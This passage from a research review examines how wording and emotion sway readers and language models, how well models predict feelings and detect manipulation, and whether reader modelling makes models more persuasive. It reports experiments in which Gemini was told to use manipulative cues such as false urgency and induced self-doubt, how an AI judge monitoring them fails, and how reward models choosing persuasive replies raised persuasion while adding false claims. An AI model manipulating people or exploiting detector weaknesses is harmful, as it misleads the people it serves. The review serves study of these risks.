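- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The most common answer, from 73% of people, was to take the certain $240 and gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. Another 86 people saw the pairs with the totals already added up, and all of them chose the better pair. A different group made a similar pattern of mistakes with real payoffs.

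No clue about the speaker's opinion could make $240 better than $250 at the same odds, so most people in the first group made an error. Writing out what the options added up to corrected it. This counts in favour of claim tracking, since a model can do the sum and state the result without predicting anyone's reaction. Knowing which sums people are likely to skip would still help, because a text that spelled out every consequence of every option would be unreadable.

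### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Most of these experiments change a number or the order of a sentence. Writers who want to stir feelings can choose from far more words, and a language model can now produce emotional wording in bulk. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional rewriting makes bad arguments harder to recognize.

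The researchers took 200 short arguments from educational websites about logical fallacies. One was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Four language models rewrote the arguments to stir an emotion such as fear or enjoyment, by adding a vivid image or a personal story, or by swapping in loaded words. This produced 800 emotional versions. Three people read each argument, chose which of five fallacies it contained (or none), and rated how convincing it was.

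The headline result uses a measure called F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose that 40 arguments contain a certain fallacy. Readers apply its name to 60 arguments and are right about 24 of them. Their precision is 24/60, or 0.4, because that share of their labels was correct. Their recall is 24/40, or 0.6, because that is the share of real cases they found. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

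which here comes to 0.48. Chen and colleagues calculated this for each kind of answer and averaged the results. Readers scored 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments in which they saw any fallacy at all fell less, from about 91% to 86%.

Emotional wording raised ratings of how convincing the arguments were by only 0.04 standard deviations, and readers gave most arguments the lowest possible score. So the rewriting interfered with people's reasoning but did little to change their minds. Under a process-based definition of manipulation, that interference could count as harm, and measuring only persuasion would not have revealed it.

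The experiment is not a clean test of wording, because some rewrites also changed the claims. In an earlier check, people judged that the models had kept the original reasoning in 89% of rewrites. Chen and colleagues then dropped the method that disrupted reasoning most often and kept the better models, so the final set was probably more faithful. But a rewrite can keep an argument's reasoning and still change its claims. One rewrite changed people who "don't like" K-pop to people who "hate" it, which is a different group, and a made-up story about a haunted hotel adds claims of its own.

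It is also unclear how much of the drop came from feelings. Readers reported feeling an emotion in only about half of their ratings. Those who felt fear scored 0.283 and those who felt sadness 0.337, compared with 0.437 for those who felt nothing and 0.528 for those who felt enjoyment. This fits the idea that fear clouds judgment, but the researchers did not control who felt what, and readers who are easily frightened may differ in other ways. Loaded words caused the largest drop with three of the four models, although they added the least text. Perhaps this is because they appear in the faulty step of an argument, while a story or an image usually comes after it.

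Finally, every argument in the set was fallacious, so the experiment cannot show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less inclined to find fault. Including sound arguments would have made it possible to tell these two effects apart.

### True stories that discouraged vaccination

The clearest evidence outside the laboratory that readers respond to more than literal truth comes from research on vaccine stories on Facebook. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, *Science*, 2024) compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about Covid vaccines. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate. One of the most widely seen, from the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination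 and that officials were investigating.

The researchers ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and accounted for how many people had seen each one. They estimated that the unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per American user, about 46 times the effect of the flagged falsehoods, which lowered them by about 0.05 points.

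Nearly all of that difference came from audience size. Flagged falsehoods did more damage per view, but few people saw them. The figure of 46 therefore doesn't show that misleading truths are more persuasive than lies. The estimate also covers only what people intended to do, and it extrapolates from a much smaller number of tested headlines.

These are different stories with different claims, so the comparison does not measure a framing effect. It does show that a story can pass a check on its literal claims and still mislead. The report of the doctor's death was true, but it led readers to conclude that the vaccine had probably killed him, which went beyond the evidence. Some healthy people die in any given fortnight, and readers need to know how many to judge whether one death after a vaccination is evidence against the vaccine. A fact-checker would have looked for that figure only after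 realising that readers would blame the vaccine.

### Whether tone changes how models read

A model whose own reading shifts with tone may be a poor judge of what a text claims. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) collected passages from old books, sorted them by emotion, and asked models factual questions about them. The small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of questions correctly on neutral passages, 31% on angry ones, and between 34% and 39% on passages with other emotions.

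Tone alone may not explain those gaps, because the passages came from different texts and contained different facts. The neutral passages averaged 177 words, while each group of emotional passages averaged between 44 and 77. The questions may also have differed in difficulty. To isolate tone, researchers have to rewrite the same passage in a different tone and keep its facts the same.

Two years earlier, the same group came closer to testing this in *Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024). They took encyclopedia passages that a search system had retrieved to answer questions, and had language models rewrite them sarcastically while keeping the facts. In a separate test, they inserted sarcastic passages with false facts next to correct ones. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

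| Model | Original passages | Sarcastic but accurate | False sarcastic passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-8B | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 |

Sarcasm alone changed accuracy by at most two points, and one model did slightly better with it. Adding false passages lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.9 points. These models were more sensitive to false information than to a mocking tone, as models that track claims should be.

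The emotion can also come from the person asking. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before each question, such as one saying the user was terrified of making the wrong decision. On school mathematics problems, this changed three models' accuracy by less than half a point, while a fourth lost up to 1.8 points. Stronger wording made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as sentences written by a model.

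Rewording the mathematics problems themselves lowered the models' scores more, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. This is weak evidence about style, because some of the paraphrases may have made the problems harder or less clear. But it does suggest that adding emotion to a question affects models less than rewriting it.

Tone affected accuracy more on questions about social situations, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotional sentence for each question, which gave more consistent gains than using one emotion throughout. An average change close to zero can therefore combine gains on some questions with losses on others.

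Developers can try to train away a model's sensitivity to tone. Reichman and colleagues (2026) showed models the same passage in two tones and penalised them when their internal processing differed in ways unrelated to emotion. When the models were trained on neutral encyclopedia questions, this method raised average accuracy by about three points compared with training on the emotional rewrites alone. But when the models were trained and tested on the passages from old books, all three models scored about five to eight points lower than with ordinary training. Tone can be a clue to meaning, as in sarcasm, so a model that learns to disregard it may lose information it needs.

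All these tests have a right answer that tone should not affect. They show that tone usually does little to stop a model from finding a fact, but not whether a frightened-sounding letter would lead a model to give more cautious advice, which is closer to what the disease problem tests in people. Many of the models tested were also small or old.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could separate inference from feeling by varying both the wording and what readers know about how it was chosen. Researchers could give patients either a survival rate or the matching death rate, and tell half of each group that a coin toss had decided which one they would see. Those patients could infer nothing from the choice of wording. If the wording affected only the patients who weren't told about the coin toss, information leakage would be a good explanation.

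If the gap remained, feelings might not be the cause, because people may draw the usual inference out of habit. The people who handed over the half-empty cup did not seem to know they were drawing one. So the researchers would also have to ask patients how the treatment compares with others, how afraid they feel, and whether they would accept it. They could tell some patients the usual survival rate so they wouldn't have to guess it. If patients then agreed about how good the treatment was, but those who read the death rate were more afraid and refused it more often, a model that predicted only conclusions would miss the difference.

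Developers need to know how much wording matters across the letters, leaflets and warnings that people act on, and testing one pair of sentences would not show this. Researchers could collect several hundred such texts, write a few versions of each, and have independent checkers confirm that every version makes the same claims. They could then send the versions to real recipients at random and record what people did. The differences between versions would also show how much a manipulator could gain by choosing among honest drafts. If the share of people who acted varied by only a fraction of a percentage point, tracking claims would be enough for most purposes. If it varied by several points even when every version gave the relevant comparisons, developers would have a much stronger reason to study readers' feelings and to worry about who else could use the results.

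## How well do models predict readers' feelings and detect manipulation?

A hospital can use a model to avoid frightening its patients only if the model can tell which wording will frighten them. Accuracy matters just as much to people who oppose training models to predict readers' feelings, because withholding further training achieves little if general models already predict them well, or if even trained models predict them badly. This accuracy is hard to measure because, in many studies of emotion prediction, researchers never ask readers what they feel.

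### Whose emotion a test measures

Suppose a woman writes to a hospital, "Thank you so much for the nine-hour wait." While she waited, she was afraid her father would die. Her letter expresses anger. The nurse who reads it can see that she is angry and feels ashamed.

| Question | Answer | Who can say |
|---|---|---|
| What did the writer feel? | Fear | The writer |
| What emotion did she put into the letter? | Anger | The writer |
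| What does the nurse think the writer feels? | Anger | The nurse |
| What does the nurse feel? | Shame | The nurse |

Only the shame is an emotional response to the text. A model could label this letter "anger" and get full marks on most tests despite being unable to predict how the letter will affect the nurse.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, point out that researchers usually label a text by asking outsiders what its author felt, then use the answers as a substitute for the author's own. To test this substitute, they collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Each post included an image and was about an emotional event. The participants recorded what they had felt and what each post expressed. Three readers then guessed these answers for each post in a subset of 1,440.

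Readers did poorly at naming the emotion an author had expressed. Individual readers scored an F1 of 0.46, and the majority view of three readers scored only 0.48. A small trained model scored 0.51, significantly better than individual readers but not than the majority. It had the advantage of training on the authors' own labels for the other 5,760 posts. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without that training, scored 0.49.

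Readers agreed with one another (0.57) more than with the author, so they were often wrong in the same way. This is partly because posts leave things out. Readers scored 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their description of the event was closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest away. The trained model's score also rose, to 0.60, when the researchers trained and tested it on the author's description of the event instead of the post. Neither a nurse nor even a very capable model is likely to guess that a daughter was afraid without knowing that her father nearly died.

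Bagdon and colleagues show that a model can match people at recognising what the author of a post felt, though people are not very good at it. They did not ask readers how the posts made them feel. Predicting readers' feelings requires that data, because labels of what outsiders think an author felt don't measure how a post affects its readers.

### Single words and whole stories

The strongest results come from the simplest material. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings of words and images with existing emotion ratings from large groups of people. On words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.89 and 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.79 for arousal, which is how calm or stirred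 up something makes a person feel.

GPT-4o may be much worse at predicting reactions to the hospital's leaflet than it is at predicting reactions to these words. Human ratings for many of the words have been public since 1999, so the models may have seen them in training. The words also differ widely in how they make people feel. Almost everybody finds "funeral" sadder than "holiday", but versions of a leaflet that make the same claims may differ only slightly in their effect, and small differences are harder to predict.

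A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each forecast is the true average reaction plus a random error. The correlation between forecasts and true reactions is then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true reactions and e is the typical size of the error. If s is 1, a correlation of 0.9 means that e is about 0.48. Now suppose the model makes errors of the same size on versions of a leaflet, but the versions differ only a fifth as much as the words did. With s at 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.38. If they differ a tenth as much, it falls to 0.20. A model that looks almost perfect on a list of words could therefore be about as weak as the predictor the insurer used to choose among its 12 drafts.

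GPT-4o's ratings also varied less than people's when Ogg and colleagues ran each rating task 20 times per model, treating each run as a separate participant. A hospital that asked the model 20 times how patients would react might get 20 similar answers and not learn that, say, one patient in ten would be terrified.

In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) come much closer to testing what readers feel as they read. They divided 39 literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, into seven segments each. In class at a Beijing university, 81 adults each read between one and ten excerpts. After each segment, they rated how pleasant, stirred up and in control they felt, on scales from 1 to 9. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the segments one at a time and gave ratings on the same scales, without seeing what came next.

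The table gives typical correlations with readers' average ratings over the course of an excerpt. The first row compares each reader's ratings with the average of the other readers' ratings.

| Predictor | Pleasantness | Arousal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Position in the excerpt | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Emotional words in the segment | 0.26 | 0.25 | Not tested |

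GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were closer to the readers' average than a typical reader's were. This does not make it a better reader, because averaging cancels out the personal quirks that affect each reader's answers.

The third row's predictions don't use the excerpt's text. They are the average ratings at each point in the other 38 excerpts. Tension tends to rise over a story, so a program that always predicts rising tension does fairly well on arousal. The fourth row's predictions come from a dictionary that lists how pleasant and arousing people find individual words. Models that relied only on these two clues would be useless for a text that breaks the usual pattern, such as one that announces something dreadful in cheerful language.

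Su and colleagues found that all three models tracked changes in pleasantness and arousal from one segment to the next better than a predictor that combined position with emotional words. They also looked at moments when readers' feelings moved at least half a point against the usual trend. At those moments, the models got the direction right 69% to 76% of the time for pleasantness, 61% to 68% for arousal and 53% to 67% for control, compared with 50% for guessing. There were only about 40 to 60 such moments on each scale. When the researchers allowed for chance in the choice of both readers and texts, the advantage over the combined predictor held up for pleasantness but was less certain for arousal.

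The models were worse at predicting how strong a feeling would be. GPT-5.6 Sol often detected when a story was getting darker but misjudged how dark it felt. On average, it rated the excerpts 0.7 points less pleasant than readers did. Its typical error for pleasantness was about 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the combined predictor, which used no information about the story.

This matters less if the hospital is comparing forecasts for a text and a plain restatement, because an error that affects both equally will cancel out. But to judge whether patients will be more frightened than the risk deserves, the hospital needs to know how strong their fear will be as well as whether the text raises or lowers it, and the models are worst at predicting strength.

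Su and colleagues' readers also had nothing at stake. A student reading a sad story in class may enjoy being sad and, unlike a patient reading about an operation, has no decision to make. The models may have recognised some of the published works. Still, the study is good evidence that general models, without special training on readers, can predict some of what a group of readers will feel.

### When readers disagree

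An average reaction is of limited use if readers react differently. In *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media*, Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) studied 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. About five readers had put each sentence into their own words. The researchers used trained programs to label the sentences and the readers' versions for ethos (support for or attacks on someone's credibility) and pathos (attempts to stir an emotion).

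A sentence and a reader's version of it had different labels in 30% of cases. Readers' versions varied more when the sentence used ethos or pathos than when it was neutral. If this pattern holds elsewhere, predictions of how "the reader" will respond are least reliable for emotional messages, where they are most needed.

The 30% figure is probably too high, because some of the differences will be labelling errors. On a sample of 100 texts, the programs scored between 0.64 and 0.73 against experts' labels. The two experts agreed on only 71% of texts for ethos and 69% for pathos. A reader can also feel an appeal to fear but leave it out when restating the sentence.

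Models can often predict the most common reading of a text. When Tint and colleagues asked students what various texts conveyed, such as the tone of a line of dialogue or the age of a blogger, GPT-4o gave the students' most common answer for 92% of the texts. This result is less impressive because some questions offered only two options. Readers' answers can also be far from a dataset's labels. On a scale from 0, where the answers give no information about the label, to 1, where they fully determine it, students scored 0.97 for the tone of dialogue but only 0.24 for the emotion of a poem.

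To forecast how a particular person will react, a model needs to know something about her. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), brings together two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, including a game that tests whether models can infer hidden personal facts. This matters for the case for withholding, which is strongest for forecasts about a named person. A fraudster may not need to know that his target has recently lost her husband if a model can work it out from her messages.

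Inferring such a fact is only part of predicting how a particular person will react. One widow might welcome a letter that mentions her husband, while another might throw it away. To show that models can predict this difference, researchers would have to compare forecasts for individuals with those individuals' reactions. Su and colleagues compared models with group averages, so their results do not show this either.

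### Learning one dataset's idea of manipulation

Many tests with "manipulation" or "deception" in their description measure whether a model manipulates people, not whether it can spot manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues list several, including DarkBench, which checks for habits such as flattering users and trying to keep them talking. A test of detection needs texts that someone has already labelled, and its results depend heavily on what the labels mean.

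Gajewska and colleagues found that their models were worse at detecting ethos (appeals to credibility) and pathos (appeals to emotion) on a second dataset. They trained their main model, the small RoBERTa, on sentences that experts had labelled for ethos and pathos. On new sentences from the same collection, it scored 0.93 for ethos and 0.90 for pathos. Its scores fell to 0.64 and 0.54 on EU DisinfoTest, a set of narratives about topics that attract disinformation, such as migration and health, which GPT-4 had rewritten to rely on credibility or emotion. Gemini 2.5, which had no special training, fell from 0.80 to 0.57 on ethos and from 0.67 to 0.51 on pathos.

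Much of the drop on ethos came from a difference in definitions. Ethos means attacks on reputation in the first dataset, such as calling the euro a failure, and borrowed authority in the second, such as quoting a Nobel laureate who has doubts about the euro. A detector trained on one will miss the other. A score above 0.9 shows mainly that a program has learned its dataset's definition. Neither definition amounts to manipulation, since quoting a Nobel laureate on economics can be a good argument.

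A message can also look innocent to a reader who hasn't seen what came before it. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tested whether programs could detect deceptive messages in a hidden-role game. Including the earlier conversation helped a language model detect them, but it didn't help older kinds of classifier.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative wording and its effects in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements in each country. Participants rated an opinion, such as their support for a policy, from 0 to 100, and then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards presented arguments for one side.

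The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues with some participants. With others, they gave it only the side to argue for and told it not to deceive or make things up. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, as the researchers explained at the end.

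The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Several of these depend on facts outside the message, such as whether an offer really ends at midnight or how dangerous a heater is, so a detector that cannot check them has to guess.

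The researchers had another language model check every reply in the public policy experiments for the cues. They first tested it on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It was right 94.8% of the time, found 93.8% of the cues, and was correct in 92.8% of the cases it flagged.

The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of it had flagged. Two laypeople labelled these replies, and the judge agreed with them on only 57.3%. Experts then labelled a small sample. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with the laypeople, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge was more reliable than laypeople. That may be true, but 0.15 is very weak agreement, which suggests that there is often no settled answer for a detector to find.

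The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it was only given a side to argue for. In practice conversations where a language model played the participant, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how often a model manipulates real users.

The extra cues did not make the model much more persuasive on public policy. The table shows the share of people who switched sides among those who started on the opposing side, calculated from the study's counts.

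| Topic | Model told to use cues | Model given only a side | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy experiments, the model used cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but the difference between 49% and 46% could easily be due to chance. Both figures were well above the result for the cards. The instructions made a clear difference for health supplements, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible.

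Individual cues also had mixed links with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly linked to what participants did afterwards. These correlations don't prove that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

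These results count against detectors that only look for emotive wording. Such a detector would rate the model instructed to manipulate as more than three times as dangerous on policy as the other version, though the two changed about as many minds. It would also find little to flag in the other version, which used no detectable cue in 91% of its replies but still won over far more people than the cards. If it treated all emotional appeals alike, it would give fear and guilt, which were associated with failure, the same weight as maligning an out-group, which was associated with success.

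Defenders of cue counting can argue that, if manipulation is a harm in itself, a detector should flag false urgency even when it doesn't sway readers and allow good arguments even when they do. This is a fair reason to count cues when studying how a model behaves, but it doesn't make the count a good measure of how much a message will influence or harm readers.

### Most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose an email provider checks 10,000 messages, of which 2%, or 200, are manipulative. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulative messages and correctly passes 95% of the others. It will flag 180 manipulative messages. It will also flag 5% of the 9,800 innocent ones, which is 490. The share of flags that are right is

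180 / (180 + 490) = 0.27

so almost three in four warnings are false. If 20% of the messages were manipulative, 82% of the same detector's warnings would be right. Many tests of detectors contain about as many positive examples as negative ones, so they make a detector look far more dependable than it would be in an ordinary inbox.

The provider has to reduce false alarms, because catching more manipulative messages would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 200, only 29% of its warnings would be right. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag at most 20 of the 9,800 innocent messages, or one in 490. In Akbulut and colleagues' practice conversations, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies even when the model's only instruction was to help the simulated participant decide. If all of those flags were mistakes, the false alarm rate would be about one in 53.

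The provider could run a second check on flagged messages. If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 87% of the messages that both flagged would be manipulative. But two language models that react to the same emotional phrases will probably make many of the same mistakes. A better second check would look at something else, such as whether a deadline in the message is real.

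A detector that is unreliable for single messages can still be useful for estimating how common manipulation is. In the example, it flags 670 messages, or 6.7%. An auditor who knows how often it makes each kind of mistake can work backwards:

(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This recovers the true figure of 2%, even though most of the flags are wrong. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the auditor believed that the detector flagged 4% of innocent messages when it actually flagged 5%, the estimate would rise to 3.1%. Comparing two versions of a model is more reliable, if the detector makes similar mistakes on both. Google DeepMind's judge is therefore better suited to showing that instructions made manipulation more common than to deciding whether a particular reply was manipulative.

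### Testing forecasts on versions of one message

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by an AISI researcher, argues that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the effect of those arguments depends on the reader, the reader's existing beliefs and the context. The speaker therefore recommends randomised trials with people.

A trial that randomly sends real recipients different versions of the same letter or leaflet, to measure how much wording matters, could also test how well a model predicts readers' responses. The model would forecast responses to each version before anyone saw it, and the researchers would then record what recipients did and ask how they felt. The most useful result would be the correlation between forecasts and effects across versions of the same letter, because correlations across unrelated texts, such as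 those for individual words, are weak evidence of how well a model can choose between drafts.

The researchers should also compare the model with simpler methods, such as counting emotional words or asking an experienced nurse to predict the reactions. They could give the model a few personal details about some recipients and see whether its predictions for them improve. They should report separately how accurately the model predicts the strength of a feeling, because it can rank the versions correctly and still badly underestimate how frightened patients will be.

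Detecting manipulation requires labels that do not come from a list of cues. Researchers could get them by showing one group a message as written and another group the same message with the facts it omits and an explanation of any pressure it applies. If the insurer's message sold policies to 12% of the first group and 4% of the second, much of its success would have depended on fathers not noticing how it worked. A detector that picked out such messages would come closer to detecting manipulation than one that picked out emotive wording. The test would need an ordinary mix of messages, most of them harmless, so that the detector's false alarms resembled those in a real inbox.

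Developers could run the whole trial twice, once with a general model and once with a copy of it trained on readers' reactions. The difference in accuracy would show how much predictive skill they would withhold from both hospitals and fraudsters by choosing not to do this training.

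## Does modelling readers make a model more persuasive?

The dual-use argument assumes that a model that predicts readers' reactions well is also good at changing their minds. The largest study of AI persuasion supports this, but also found that models persuade largely by giving people a lot of facts, which takes no special understanding of the reader.

### Picking the reply most likely to change someone's mind

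*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about politics with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the average difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

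To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn of new conversations, the reward model picked, from at least 12 candidates, the reply it predicted would move the person's opinion most.

This procedure, which the insurer used on its 12 drafts, added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two versions of Llama that anyone can download. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop but would also need a reward model, and building this one required tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions researchers had measured. Training the Llama models to imitate about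 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The reward model had a much smaller effect on the persuasiveness of commercial models. It added nothing in one experiment and 0.80 points in another, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. They also think they may have underestimated how much a reward model can help, because theirs chose only among replies that a model had written under the same instructions.

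The table compares these gains with others from the same experiments. Most of the starting effects come from the version Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the reader | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
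| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 |

### Facts did better than psychology

The gain from facts comes from a comparison of eight sets of instructions, randomly assigned to conversations. The basic set told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The most successful set told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, and the next best beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two methods that rely on understanding the other person did worse than the basic instructions. Moral reframing ties a position to values the reader already holds, and in deep canvassing the persuader draws out the reader's views and listens before arguing.

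Giving models personal information about participants also did little to make them more persuasive. The researchers tried putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons in the model's instructions. They also trained persuading models and reward models on details such as age, education and party. No method increased persuasion by more than a point.

The reward model increased persuasiveness without being taught a theory of persuasion, which supports the claim that building a predictor of readers' responses also provides a way to persuade them. The results for strategies weaken the case for withholding reader modelling. Instructions that anyone can type increased persuasiveness as much as the reward model did with open models, and more than three times as much with commercial ones. People could still use these instructions if developers withheld reader modelling.

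However, the comparison of strategies did not measure how well the models understood readers. A model may be bad at moral reframing because it misjudges people's values, in which case modelling readers better would help. The personal information was also mostly about demographics and opinions, so it provides little evidence about how a model could use a prediction of someone's fear.

It is also unclear what the reward model had learned to look for. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim that a model made went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The replies that the reward model chose for the open models contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. If each of those was worth the usual amount, they added

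1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points

out of a gain of 2.32. The other two points must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts, clearer explanations or a more appealing tone. The calculation is rough, because a rate that holds between strategies may not hold between replies. But it suggests that the reward model did more than count facts, and that some of what it predicted was particular to how people react.

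### More claims and more false ones

Models that made more factual claims also got a larger share of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be the most persuasive, models made 22 claims on average, and 30% were inaccurate.

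The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones made a model more persuasive. A rule against negligent falsehoods would protect people from bad information, but a persuader who obeyed it might be nearly as effective.

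### A contest with expert persuaders

If models persuade by supplying facts quickly, slowing them down should make them less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of a contest between AI and people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model, and rated their agreement with one of ten policies before and after the conversation.

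The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point.

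| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared. The margin of error was about 1.7 points either way.

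The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, which a model that tracks claims could have warned them about. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt the persuader had made things up.

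These results fit the idea that facts account for most of the persuasion, but they do not show that understanding people is useless. The limits took away more than facts, since participants' ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12. The slowed-down AI was also as persuasive as coached champion debaters who could type no faster than it could. It may have understood people as well as the debaters did, or understood them less well and made up for it in some other way.

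In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were also no more persuasive than the ones they built around facts.

### Persuading people without discovering their views

A good general argument about politics works on many people, so it is hard to tell whether the persuader has understood the person being persuaded. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which general arguments fail.

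In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target starts out preferring C and knows only some of the proposals' effects. Two particular facts would make it switch to A, but if it learned everything it would choose B. The persuader has to find out what the target knows and cares about, and reveal only those two facts. The researchers showed the persuader the target's knowledge and values in some games and hid this information in others.

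The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, it was a person playing a role with assigned values, and in the third, a person with their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's model o3 and human persuaders won.

| Target | Views hidden: o3 | Views hidden: people | Views shown: o3 | Views shown: people |
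|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the target's views, it won no more often against the program than it would have by revealing facts at random, which wins up to about 10% of games. It won far more often against people. In both experiments with human targets, o3 also won more often than human persuaders did, but when the targets' views were hidden, the difference was small enough to be luck.

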